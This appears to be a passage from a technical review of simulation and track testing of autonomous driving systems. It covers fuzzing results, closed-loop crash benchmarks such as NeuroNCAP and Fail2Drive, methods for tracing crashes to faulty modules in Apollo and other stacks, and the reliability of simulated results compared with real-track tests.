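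Zhong and colleagues used a testing tool called AutoFuzz to test lbc, a learned controller that drives from camera images, and two hand-written controllers. One of the hand-written controllers had produced the driving data lbc learned from. In 700 simulations of one scenario, AutoFuzz found 575 distinct violations by lbc, 70 by the controller it had imitated and 80 by the other.

Lbc evidently did much worse than the controller it was trained to imitate, but these numbers don't measure the effect of imitation alone. The hand-written controllers received the true positions of other road users, while lbc had to find them in images. The controllers also faced different scenes, because a separate search was run for each one.

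A few faults could also account for all 575 "distinct" violations. Two violations count as distinct if enough parameters differ between the scenes, apparently half of them by default. A numerical parameter counts as different if it changes by at least a tenth of its range. (The paper's text swaps these two thresholds, but its results fit this order better.) A change in the weather or in the color of a distant car therefore counts as much as a change in the car that lbc hit.

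In one of the crashes, the car ahead of lbc slowed down for a crossing pedestrian and hid the pedestrian from lbc's camera. When that car drove at 3 m/s, lbc hit the pedestrian. At 4 m/s, lbc detected the pedestrian earlier and braked in time, and at 2 m/s it detected the pedestrian late but was moving slowly enough to stop. Testing only at 2 and 4 m/s would have missed the failure. Zhong and colleagues say that lbc could have avoided the crash by braking as soon as the pedestrian came into view.

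AutoFuzz also found an average of 76 distinct collisions in 240 simulations of Apollo 6.0 turning left at a traffic light. In one of the two collisions examined, Apollo detected a pedestrian too late. In the other, it tracked a truck steadily but planned its own speed badly. The scenario, simulator and sensors differed from those in lbc's tests, so the results don't show whether Apollo or lbc drives better.

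### Dangerous vehicles in recorded drives

CARLA's images look artificial, which could by itself cause errors in a model trained on real photographs. *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by building its tests from real drives. It trains a neural renderer on each of 14 sequences from nuScenes. The renderer can produce camera images from positions where the recording car never was, and can move a recorded vehicle to a new place.

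Each test replaced the moving traffic with one vehicle, placed so that it and the tested car would collide after about four seconds if the tested car kept its speed and steering. The other vehicle was standing in the tested car's lane, driving toward it in that lane, or crossing from the side. Each scenario was run 100 times with small random changes to the other vehicle's position, heading and speed.

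The researchers tested UniAD and VAD, two end-to-end models trained on nuScenes, with and without a trajectory correction. This conventional optimization step moves points on the planned path away from where the model predicts other objects will be. UniAD normally includes it, and the researchers added a version to VAD. For comparison, they wrote a simple braking rule that uses the models' own perception. The rule keeps a constant speed and brakes if an object is within 2 m of the car's line of travel and less than two seconds ahead.

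| Driver | Collisions, stationary vehicle | Collisions, oncoming vehicle | Collisions, crossing vehicle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, no correction | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% | 88.6% |
| UniAD, corrected | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% | 68.7% |
| VAD, no correction | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% | 92.5% |
| VAD, corrected | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| Braking rule with UniAD's perception | 9.6% | 100% | 100% | 69.9% |
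| Braking rule with VAD's perception | 6.0% | 100% | 100% | 68.7% |

Without the correction, both models usually drove into a stationary vehicle (first column), although a two-line rule using their own perception nearly always stopped the car. Both had detected the vehicle in at least 97% of images at 5 to 15 m. The planning part had this information but didn't use it to stop, which is why a correction using the model's own predictions prevented so many of these crashes.

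The braking rule's 100% rates are weak evidence of how difficult the other two scenarios are. Braking alone can't prevent a collision with an oncoming vehicle. A car can avoid a crossing vehicle by braking, but the rule brakes only once that vehicle is almost in front of the car, which is presumably too late.

The correction also caused some crashes. It moves each point of the path separately and takes too little account of the car's size, so some adjustments were too small and the car clipped the other vehicle. In other runs, it pushed points on the far side of the other vehicle further away, which made the car steer into that vehicle and accelerate just before impact.

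The inserted vehicle follows a fixed path and never reacts, whereas a real oncoming driver would probably brake or swerve. The renderer also can't produce rain or pedestrians. Ljungbergh and colleagues present the test as a minimum and argue that a model should be considered unsafe if it can't handle every scenario, however well it scores on other tests.

### What a recording cannot test

On the unaltered recordings of the same 14 sequences, UniAD's planned path led to a collision within three seconds only 0.21% of the time, and VAD's did so 0.11% of the time. When the researchers replaced the real images with rendered ones and changed nothing else, the rates were 0.24% and 0.08%, so the rendering doesn't explain the crashes. In the recordings, no vehicle was on a collision course, and the models' plans did not control the car.

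The most common score on recordings is the average distance between the model's planned path and the driver's path. If a car can safely pass an obstacle on either side, a model that picks the side the driver didn't take gets a bad score. Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026), in *CriticalScenes*, found that this score and closed-loop safety can move in opposite directions. They gave SparseDrive, a newer end-to-end model, extra training on artificial near-collisions. Its path error three seconds ahead on ordinary recordings rose from 0.95 to 1.62 m, but its collision rate in NeuroNCAP fell from 52.7% to 28.2%. After similar training, UniAD's path error on a set of critical scenes fell from 16.77 to 1.99 m, but its collision rate fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%. Each collision rate comes from 2,000 closed-loop runs.

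Training on recordings can make a model less safe. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that AutoVLA, a vision-language-action model, got safely past the conflict point in 59.5% of runs of a target scenario before further open-loop training, but only 22.7% afterward. In a matching control scenario, its progress score rose slightly, from 0.948 to 0.978, so the model could have appeared to improve in a test of ordinary driving.

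Some scores on recordings match closed-loop results better than others. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested UniAD checkpoints from different points in training. The share of planned paths that hit something followed the same trend as closed-loop success, with larger fluctuations, while the path error followed a different trend. For SparseDrive, however, the collision rate on ordinary recordings rose from 0.23% to 0.34% while closed-loop collisions fell.

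### Newer models in photorealistic tests

The 2026 rerun of NeuroNCAP shows some progress since 2024. Before any extra training, SparseDrive hit a crossing vehicle in 32.8% of runs, compared with 76.8% for UniAD, and an oncoming one in 69.0%, compared with 90.2%. But it hit stationary vehicles more often than UniAD did, in 56.3% of runs compared with 33.1%. SparseDrive had detected the inserted vehicle in 93.5% of the unobstructed views between 5 and 35 m, so most of these crashes also happened despite correct detection.

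*VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) tested a driving model built on a network that generates video. In NeuroNCAP's oncoming-vehicle scenarios, the model averaged 2.38 out of 5, which the paper reports as the best result at the time. NeuroNCAP awards 5 points for avoiding a collision and up to 4 for hitting the vehicle at a reduced speed. The car therefore avoided a collision in at most 48% of runs, and in fewer if any collision earned partial points.

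*HUGSIM* (2024) introduced a similar simulator with more scenes and with traffic that reacts. In its harder scenarios, an aggressive vehicle predicts where the tested car will go, picks the path that brings it closest to that car, and revises the path as the car responds. The score for each moment depends mainly on avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and the simulator multiplies the average of these scores by the share of the route completed. Without that multiplication, as *MORE* (2026) points out, a car that never moved could score well.

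*Latent-WAM++* (2026) reports results in the HUGSIM simulator for a model that was not trained there. Over 436 scenarios (80 easy, 157 medium, 96 hard and 103 extreme), the model completed 47.0% of the route on average and had a driving score of 30.1 out of 100. Some collisions with a vehicle that keeps steering toward the car may be unavoidable, so the low average may not be entirely due to the model's errors.

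Cut-ins are difficult to stage for a driver whose speed the tester can't predict, because a vehicle on a fixed schedule may arrive too early or too late. *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore chooses the vehicle that cuts in during the run, and switches to another if the tested car's speed makes the maneuver infeasible. The merge must end 0.5 to 10 m ahead of the tested car. With the braking and delay used earlier for cut-ins, even a car with a 10 m gap can avoid a collision only if it is closing at less than about 8 m/s.

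Reinforcement learning can overcome the limits of imitation because the model learns from the results of its own driving, and so also practices recovering from its errors. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that this closed-loop training substantially reduced collisions over 1,000 test scenes, but the company was evaluating its own model on scenes it selected.

### Work zones and pedestrians

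Many driving models are trained and tested on the same CARLA scenarios, so a high score may partly reflect memorization. *Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) tests SimLingo and LEAD, two models that do well on Bench2Drive, on 100 new routes. SimLingo is a vision-language-action model that uses only cameras, while LEAD also uses LiDAR and radar. Of the routes, 75 have work zones, 10 have pedestrians stepping into the road, and 15 have pedestrians hidden behind vehicles or buildings.

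LEAD completed 37% of these routes successfully, compared with 82.1% on Bench2Drive. SimLingo completed 48% successfully, compared with 67.3% on Bench2Drive. LEAD had a collision on 43 of the 100 routes and SimLingo on 45. At night in storms, SimLingo hit fixed objects on 16 of 33 routes, compared with 6 of 34 on clear days. LEAD had no such increase, which Sahu and colleagues attribute to its extra sensors.

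In another run, on a stormy night, a child ran into the road. LEAD alternately braked and accelerated, and hit the child at 20.7 km/h after the child had been in view for 1.2 seconds. SimLingo had 0.65 seconds and hit the child at 35.9 km/h. At that speed, the car was about 6.5 m away when the child appeared, and it needed 6.6 m to stop even with hard braking at 7.5 m/s² and no delay. SimLingo therefore could not have stopped in time, and its mistake, if any, was approaching too fast.

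### Unfamiliar obstacles

A model may do worse on a new set of routes simply because they are harder than the old ones. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) controls for this with 100 pairs of short CARLA routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one uses a standard scenario and the other changes one thing, such as replacing a pedestrian with an animal. The researchers ran seven learned models three times each, along with a hand-written expert program.

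| Driver | Input | Success, standard routes | Success, changed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% |
| Orion (vision-language-action) | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| SimLingo (vision-language-action) | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | Cameras and LiDAR | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% |
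| Hand-written expert | True object positions | 97.0% | 95.3% |

PlanT 2.0 had the largest drop of all. It is a learned planner that receives the true positions of objects, so perception can't have caused its failures. In one test, the researchers removed the traffic cones from a construction site and left the large warning sign in the road. PlanT's score, which combines success with driving quality, fell from 100 to 0. TransFuser++ depended on the sign instead, and its score fell from 33 to 0 without it.

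Gerstenecker and colleagues also blocked the whole road with trucks, vans or hay bales, so the car had to stop and wait. In one run, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle in its way but planned to continue at full speed. When a wall blocked the road, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it, every model's score fell from around 100 to 0. That includes TransFuser++, whose LiDAR measures the distance to a wall regardless of the picture.

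When a group of pedestrians walked along the lane ahead, SimLingo collided with them in 87% of runs. It often slowed down, but the text it generated while driving frequently described a car or cyclist that wasn't there.

The models did much better when they only had to brake for something with a changed appearance, with the combined score of the four best models falling by 7.2% on average. Three of the four were unaffected by stickers or snow on stop signs, and the two whose detections the researchers examined were more likely to respond correctly to upright animals such as deer than to pigs or crocodiles. The models mostly ignored objects that didn't block their path, although PlanT swerved around a mailbox on the centerline.

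### Comparisons with hand-written driving

The hand-written expert beat every learned model in Fail2Drive, but its developers had extended its rules to cover the new scenarios, and it didn't have to detect anything. In NeuroNCAP, however, the learned model VAD, with the trajectory correction, crashed in 50.7% of runs, compared with about 69% for the braking rule, because VAD could steer as well as brake. The braking rule is far simpler than a driving stack such as Apollo.

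Yang, Zhou and Chen came closer to a direct comparison in their fuzzing study, but they ran a reduced test on Autoware, so its violation totals aren't comparable with those of the two end-to-end models.

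## Finding which component was at fault

When an end-to-end model crashes, little besides its trained networks could be at fault. A crash by Apollo or Autoware could come from a network, the hand-written code around it or a badly chosen setting, and it can look the same from outside in each case.

Investigators can test a suspected cause by changing one thing (a module's output, the scene or a software setting) and running the simulation again. If the crash no longer happens, the thing they changed contributed to it.

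### Correcting one module's output

A simulator stores the true position of every object, so testers can replace a module's output with the correct answer. Fremont and colleagues did this when they traced TaxiNet's failures to its neural network.

*Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to Apollo 7.0. Its tool can replace the outputs of perception, prediction and localization with true values from the simulator. To replace control, it moves the car exactly along the planned path. Nobody has a perfect planner to substitute, so the tool assesses planning by elimination.

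The tool first reruns the scene with everything except planning corrected. If the car still breaks the rule, the tool attributes the failure to planning. Otherwise, it corrects one module at a time, starting with perception, and attributes the failure to the first one whose correction prevents it.

The tool then narrows the fault to a single message. For modules other than planning, it finds the last moment when correcting the module would still have prevented the failure. It first corrects the output from halfway through the run onward. If that prevents the failure, it tries a later starting point; if not, an earlier one. Repeated halving can find one message among 1,000 in about ten reruns. Two runs never match exactly, so the tool treats messages as equivalent if the car had nearly the same position, speed and acceleration.

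The tool correctly identified the faulty module for all eight real bugs in the test, seven in planning and one in perception, and for every fault the researchers had inserted. Each analysis took at most 21 minutes. Planning bugs took only about three minutes because they need few reruns.

These results come from runs with one known fault each. Elimination could also blame a component that isn't at fault. If another car cuts in too close for any planner to avoid a crash, the crash will still happen with perfect inputs, and the tool will attribute it to planning.

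### Changing the scene, then the settings

Switching off shadows in the TaxiNet tests showed what in the scene had caused the failures. In a driving stack, changing the scene changes the input to several modules at once, so such a test doesn't identify the faulty one. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) therefore changes the scene first and then the software's settings. It applies this method to 144 simulated accidents from earlier studies, 128 with Apollo 7.0 and 16 with LAV, an open-source research system.

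In one of the accidents, LAV stopped in the middle of a roundabout for no obvious reason. ROCAS replayed the run, searched for the smallest change to the surroundings that would prevent the stop, and found that removing a red truck was enough. LAV uses a network to estimate the probability that the car should brake from a camera image, and it brakes if the estimate exceeds 0.1. The truck looked enough like a red light to raise the estimate to about 0.2. Raising the threshold prevented the stop, but raising LAV's speed limit did not.

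The search for a setting has to rule out trivial answers, since a car that never moves never crashes. Feng and colleagues therefore require the car to drive almost the same way until shortly before the accident. If $C$ is the list of settings and $\Delta C$ a change to it, they look for

$$\min_{\Delta C}\ \lVert\Delta C\rVert\quad\text{such that no accident occurs and}\quad \sum_{t<d-\tau}\lVert x(t)-x'(t)\rVert<\epsilon$$

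where $x(t)$ and $x'(t)$ are the car's states before and after the change, $d$ is the time of the accident and $\tau$ is a short period before it.

Apollo has 1,114 settings, and a search through all of them found no answer in 12 hours. ROCAS narrows the search by comparing the messages between modules in the accident with those in the accident-free run. It scores each pair of messages from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), then finds the module whose score jumps first in the chain of changes leading to the accident. It searches only that module's settings, and each of Apollo's four main modules has at most 222.

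These are the results for Apollo:

| What Apollo did | Accidents | Scene change that prevented it | Module named | Setting change that prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated a slowly moving car as stationary and hit it | 37 | Car's speed raised from 0.98 to 1.2 m/s | Prediction | Speed below which an object counts as stationary, from 0.99 to 0.50 m/s |
| Stopped for two stationary vehicles with enough room between them | 3 | One vehicle moved 5 cm | Planning | Sideways clearance, from 0.6 to 0.2 m |
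| Hit an oncoming truck while turning left | 3 | Truck turned 10° and moved 20 cm | Planning | Minimum overtaking distance, from 10 to 40 m |
| Overtook a left-turning vehicle too aggressively | 43 | Vehicle slowed from 6 to 4 m/s | Planning | Yielding distance, from 5 to 2 m |
| Switched between overtaking and yielding until it was too late to stop | 36 | Car moved 70 cm | Planning | Time allowed for overtaking, from 3 to 2 s |
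| Hit a truck sliding on a wet road | 2 | Truck turned 10° | Planning | Safety clearance, from 0.1 to 1.0 m |
| Collided with vehicles coming from the side or behind | 4 | Vehicle moved 50 cm | Perception | None found |

ROCAS traced five of the seven types to planning, one to prediction and one to perception. Planning accounts for 87 of the 128 accidents.

Neither of the other two types is good evidence against a trained network. In the prediction case, the other car was moving at 0.98 m/s, just below the hand-set threshold of 0.99 m/s at which Apollo starts to treat an object as moving. In the perception case, Feng and colleagues blame a missing feature, because driving software generally has no way to avoid being hit from the side or behind.

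ROCAS changes only settings, so it could hardly have found a fault in a network's weights. Two of the five accident types in LAV began with the braking network's output, but ROCAS still proposed new thresholds. In one case, LAV responded to the wrong traffic light, and ROCAS raised the braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. LAV would then ignore a real red light unless the network's estimate was above 0.9.

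Feng and colleagues ran 200 slightly altered versions of the original scenes, and the software completed more trips with each of the new settings than with the old ones. But tests on small variations of an accident give little evidence of how the software would handle ordinary red lights elsewhere. The researchers say an engineer still has to examine how the software uses the setting.

A second study supports the diagnosis of Apollo's unnecessary stop between two vehicles. Wan and colleagues analyzed what appears to be the same fault by comparing the code that ran in a failed planning step with the code that ran in a similar successful one. The comparison reduced the code to inspect from about 400,000 lines to 53 and led them to the same clearance setting.

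### When several modules contribute

In a fatal crash involving an Uber test car, the software wrongly predicted the path of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. According to Wan and colleagues' summary of the accident investigators' report, the perception software had kept changing its classification of her. Each change erased the record of her earlier movement, which the prediction depended on. Either a steadier classification or code that kept the record when the classification changed might have prevented the crash.

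An invented example shows how the component found at fault can depend on the method used. Suppose the planner leaves 50 cm between the car and a parked van. Perception places the van 30 cm farther away than it is, and the controller lets the car drift 30 cm toward it. The second column below shows the remaining space, and the third shows the space that would remain if the planner left only 20 cm.

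| What the tester corrects | Space left, 50 cm planned | Space left, 20 cm planned |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −10 cm (collision) | −40 cm (collision) |
| Perception | 20 cm | −10 cm (collision) |
| Control | 20 cm | −10 cm (collision) |
| Both | 50 cm | 20 cm |

When the planned clearance is 50 cm, correcting either perception or control prevents the collision. Wan and colleagues' tool would identify perception as the fault because it tests perception first. A search through the planner's settings would find that a clearance of 70 cm also prevents the collision, which suggests that planning was at fault. When the planned clearance is 20 cm, correcting perception or control alone doesn't prevent the collision, but correcting both does, so the tool would rule out the planner without identifying another component as the cause.

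Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they assume only one module is faulty. They argue that two independent faults in the same mile should be extremely rare, since Waymo's cars have gone up to 18,000 miles without a human taking over. But module errors needn't be independent, as the Uber crash shows, and Waymo's record doesn't apply to Apollo.

Measurements on another driving stack, Pylot, suggest that errors in several modules are common. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (*MoDitector*, 2025) ran two existing testing tools on Pylot for six hours each and checked which modules had made errors before each collision. They judged each module's output given the input it had received. For example, they counted a planning error only if the planned path ran into the predicted path of an object that Pylot had detected.

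| Only module in error | Collisions found by AV-Fuzzer | Collisions found by BehAVExplor |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 9 | 6 |
| Prediction | 17 | 57 |
| Planning | 23 | 9 |
| Control | 2 | 3 |
| No single module | 47 | 190 |

No single module was at fault in 48% of the collisions found by AV-Fuzzer and 72% of those found by BehAVExplor, typically because several modules had made errors. Both tools tested the same software, but when only one module was in error, it was most often planning with one tool and prediction with the other. So which modules are found at fault depends heavily on how the tool searches.

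Some of the errors may not have contributed to the collisions. When Wang and colleagues added random errors of up to 0.5 m to one module in 100 normal runs, the car failed in only 17% of runs with prediction errors and 31% with planning errors. The table may therefore overstate how often several modules jointly caused a collision. Testing this would require rerunning the collisions with the errors corrected.

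Their own tool, MoDitector, searches for collisions in which a chosen module is wrong and the others are right. It scores each run by

$$\text{score}=\sum_{t}\bigl(e_{\text{chosen}}(t)-\bar e_{\text{others}}(t)\bigr)-d_{\min}$$

where $e_{\text{chosen}}$ is the chosen module's error, $\bar e_{\text{others}}$ is the average error of the others and $d_{\min}$ is the closest the car came to another object. The sum covers the last part of the run, and the tool mutates the highest-scoring scenes most often.

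MoDitector found an average of 216.7 single-module failures (55.3 in perception, 75.3 in prediction, 71.7 in planning and 14.3 in control), compared with 79.0 for the best existing tool. Developers can use such failures to work on one module at a time. However, the counts don't show which module fails most in ordinary driving, because the search targeted each module in turn.

A module that behaves abnormally may only be passing on another module's error or compensating for it, so newer diagnostic tools try to separate causes from side effects. ROCAS starts with the module that changes first, while *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) proposes checking which module's behavior best explains the failure.

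### Turning a failure into regression tests

After repairing a fault, developers need regression tests to check that it hasn't returned each time the software changes. The original scene alone is a weak test, because a change can let the software pass in that scene without removing the fault. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) therefore generates variations of failures that DriveFuzz found in Autoware.

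A language model first describes how the failure happened, for example that a vehicle partly blocked the route and Autoware neither slowed down nor went around it. It then proposes changes, such as different weather, that should preserve this sequence of events, and ordinary code turns the proposals into scenes. The researchers' "root cause" is therefore an interaction on the road. The new scenes can show that a failure has returned, but they don't identify the module responsible.

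Six language models each produced one variation of every failure in a set of 30. Of the 180 new scenes, 94 led to a rule violation, but reviewers could confirm the original sequence of events in only 65. A regression test that checks only for a rule violation could therefore count a different failure as the old one.

Language models that received only a summary of the scene and the type of violation preserved the original failure in 53 of 180 cases. The difference between 65 and 53 could be due to chance (p = 0.104). When the researchers also counted partly preserved failures, the totals were 99 and 80, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.011). But this test treats the 180 cases as independent, although they come from only 30 failures, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

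### What developers repair

Developers' bug fixes also involve planning more often than perception or prediction. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025) classified 1,331 bug fixes, 338 in Apollo and 993 in Autoware. It linked 286 to planning and navigation algorithms, 39 to perception and sensing, and 15 to prediction. Similarly, 17 of the 30 bugs that DriveFuzz found were in planning.

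Developers also repair many things that a driving test would rarely reveal. About 17% of the repairs concerned the build process, external libraries, documentation or the user interface. Fixes related to stopping and parking appeared 178 times, but Chen and colleagues found few studies of those functions. Fuzzers may be missing faults in these functions because they mostly test a car driving from one place to another.

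The number of fixes also depends on where developers spend their time. Path-planning improvements made up 27.3% of repairs in Autoware but 9.2% in Apollo. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to Autoware's larger planning module and its many outside contributors.

Faults in trained networks would be hard to find in this collection because it includes only single-file changes that developers described as fixes. Retraining a network usually produces new weights and may involve no bug report. Faults in ordinary code can also look like network errors. In one case, when the traffic-light data from perception was out of date, Autoware deleted the signals from another source and kept the old ones. An engineer who saw the car respond to an old signal might suspect the network that recognizes traffic lights, but the fix changed one line of code.

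In Apollo, 12.4% of repairs concerned how modules work together, as did 4.6% of those in Autoware. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) cites a study of 221 bugs in robot software, which found that failures often involved several components even when developers fixed them in a single file. The location of a repair can therefore make a failure involving several modules look like the fault of one.

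### How many failures lie in trained networks

The share of failures traced to trained networks ranges from none to all:

| System and test | What the researchers traced | Traced to a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet, true values substituted | All failed runs | All |
| LAV, ROCAS | 5 accident types | At least 2 |
| Apollo 3.5, AV-Fuzzer | 5 crash types | 1, possibly 3 |
| Apollo 7.0, ROCAS | 7 accident types | 0 |
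| Autoware and Behavior Agent, DriveFuzz | 30 bugs | 0 |

Much of this range reflects how the systems are built. TaxiNet's hand-written part is a single steering rule, while Apollo has a large hand-written planner that can fail in many ways. The rows also use different units. One "type" can cover 2 accidents or 43, and one bug in the code can cause any number of crashes.

The two zeros are weak evidence that the networks in Apollo and Autoware are reliable, because neither method was suited to finding faults in networks. SimsV, which searched for missed objects, did find collisions in Apollo 7.0 that followed perception errors.

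Fuzzing, ROCAS and the repair records all support the narrower conclusion that hand-written planning causes many failures in driving stacks. To measure what share of failures the networks cause, researchers would need to rerun each failure in a random sample with every combination of modules corrected. Wan and colleagues can replace four modules, which gives 16 combinations per failure, and a fault in the planner could still be identified only by elimination.

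## Whether simulated failures occur on a real track

Nearly all the failures described so far happened only in a simulator. A failure that would never occur in a real vehicle is a false alarm, and engineers may spend weeks on a flaw in the simulator. A simulator can also create false confidence by passing software that fails on the road.

Researchers seldom measure how often either happens. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving. Of these, 132 directly compared simulation with reality, but more often on measures such as detection accuracy or speed than on test results. Only 26 of the 235 studies reported collision rates, and 8 reported how often the vehicle passed its tests or a human had to take over.

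### A hesitating pedestrian

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) repeated simulated tests with a real car at GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California. They scanned part of the site with LiDAR and cameras and built a copy of it in the LGSVL simulator. In both places, Apollo 3.5 had to turn right at an intersection while a pedestrian crossed the road, hesitated partway and then walked on.

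The scenario varied when the pedestrian set off (7 to 15 seconds after the car), how far the pedestrian walked before stopping (4 to 7 m), and how long the pedestrian stood still (1 to 3 seconds). The specification required the car's center to stay more than 2.5 m from the pedestrian's center. The front bumper is 2.1 m ahead of the car's center, so a pedestrian in front of the car at that limit is almost touching the bumper.

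VerifAI ran 1,294 simulated tests, and 2% of them broke the rule. The researchers picked seven tests to repeat on the track. F1 and F2 had failed in simulation. M1 to M3 had passed but had settings close to those of failed tests. S1 and S2 had passed, and so had the tests with similar settings. The track tests used a Lincoln MKZ and a pedestrian dummy on a platform that a motor pulled across the road.

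| Test | Closest distance in simulation (m) | Closest distance in each track run (m) | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

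The tests that were unsafe in simulation were run eight times on the track. Five of those runs were unsafe, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of the other tests, 14 were safe. If the 23 runs were independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time.

The simulator therefore helped the researchers choose tests, which matters because track testing takes a lot of labor. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for about 25 runs. At the simulator's 2% failure rate, 23 randomly chosen track tests would probably have produced no unsafe runs.

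The 62.5% rate comes from only eight runs of two tests, so the true rate for those tests could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%. The rate can't be generalized to all simulated failures, because the two tests had similar settings and came from the same cluster of failures. The simulator had found other failures in which the pedestrian set off late, but the track equipment could not easily reproduce them.

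M3 was the only test that passed in simulation and then failed on the track. Its simulated distance of 5.85 m was greater than that of S1, which the researchers considered robustly safe. They had classed M3 as marginal because tests with similar settings failed. In this case, those neighboring tests were a better indicator of the track failure than M3's own robustness value.

### What went wrong in the six unsafe runs

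Fremont and colleagues replayed the track recordings in Apollo's display tool to look for causes. Before the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, it predicted the pedestrian would walk around the car, so it moved forward. In the other four runs, the planner kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going first.

One failure was in perception, one in prediction and four in planning. The perception failure probably came from a trained network. The researchers call these causes hypotheses and did not rerun any test with the suspected error corrected.

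The same test could fail for different reasons on the track. One unsafe run of F1 involved perception and the other planning. Of the three unsafe runs of F2, one involved prediction and two involved planning. The paper gives no causes for the simulated failures of these tests. The simulator found situations that were dangerous for Apollo, but we can't tell whether Apollo made the same mistakes in simulation as on the track.

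### Measuring the difference between two runs

Track runs of the same test varied widely. In M2, the closest distance ranged from 3.40 to 14.38 m. Some of this variation came from the equipment. The dummy's motor had no automatic trigger, so a person had to start it when a countdown ended. GPS errors could also shift the car's starting position.

To reduce the effect of such errors, the researchers simulated four track runs five more times each, using the actual timings from the track. They then compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod distance, which accounts for both position and timing.

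Imagine playing videos of two runs side by side, and speeding up or slowing down one of them to keep the two cars as close together as possible. The Skorokhod distance is the larger of two numbers, the greatest time shift this needs (in seconds) and the greatest gap that remains between the cars (in meters). For two runs $x$ and $y$,

$$D(x,y)=\min_{r}\,\max\Bigl\{\max_t|r(t)-t|,\;\max_t\lVert x(t)-y(r(t))\rVert\Bigr\}$$

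where $r$ matches each time $t$ in the first run to a time $r(t)$ in the second, keeping events in order. For example, suppose two cars follow the same path at 5 m/s, one of them 2 seconds late. They are 10 m apart at any given instant, but the Skorokhod distance is at most 2, because a shift of 2 seconds lines them up.

The average distance between a track run and its simulations was 5.1 to 5.9 for three runs and 10.9 for the one that ended in the collision. (The paper lists one of the four as a run of "S3", which is not among the seven tests.) A distance of 5 means that, however we adjust the timing, at some moment the cars are at least 5 m apart or the runs are at least 5 seconds out of step. This distance depends only on the worst moment. A second measure, which averages over the whole run, was 0.9 to 1.4, so most of each simulated path was fairly close to the real one.

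If the Skorokhod distance between the simulated and real paths were small, engineers could use it to apply a safety guarantee from simulation to the real car. For example, if the car never strayed more than 1 m from its simulated path, a simulated margin of 3 m would be enough to keep it safe. The largest margin in the seven simulated tests was 3.45 m, so a deviation of 5 m could eliminate it. The simulator was therefore accurate enough to help engineers choose track tests, but they would still need to run those tests.

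The simulated car turned visibly more sharply than the real one. The researchers suspect that the simulator did not correctly model the slight uphill slope.

### Simulator faults and unstable results

The five simulations of each track run also differed from one another by average Skorokhod distances of 1.1 to 3.7. According to Fremont and colleagues, LGSVL is deterministic, so the variation must have come from Apollo or from the connection between the two programs.

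*DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such variation changes a test result. The team collected 658 simulated Apollo collisions from eight test generators and ran each test nine more times. A single rerun reproduced 86% to 91% of the collisions, and only 471 (71.6%) recurred in all nine. In one scenario, Apollo cut off and hit a vehicle waiting at a traffic light, but Apollo avoided the collision in 16 of 20 simulations.

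Apollo's planner always produces the same path from the same input. But the modules run in parallel, so small timing differences change which messages the planner has when it starts a calculation. Huai and colleagues recorded the messages and fed the same combinations back to the planner, which reproduced the faulty path for all 658 collisions. Developers can use this replay to check a repair to the planner, but it doesn't show that the original crash is any more likely to happen on a road.

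Simulators can also give different results when the same scenario is repeated. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reported significant variation between CARLA runs with identical starting conditions, and the problem persists in a later version. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran the 220 Bench2Drive scenarios ten times each with the end-to-end model TransFuser++. The results changed between runs in 96 scenarios (43.6%).

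In one of these scenarios, a vehicle cut in from the right. In one run, the vehicle got ahead of the tested car before cutting in, and a severe collision ended the test. In another, the vehicle was still slightly behind when it cut in, and the tested car recovered from a lighter collision and finished the route. In 217 of the 220 scenarios, the runs began to differ within the first three sets of sensor data, so the differences probably come from how CARLA sets up a scene.

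Osikowicz and colleagues counted a result as changed if the number of violations of any rule changed. The 43.6% therefore includes more than tests that switched between passing and failing, since a test in which the car crashed once in some runs and twice in others also counted. Violation counts varied most for the rule against driving much more slowly than other traffic, followed by the rule against hitting other vehicles.

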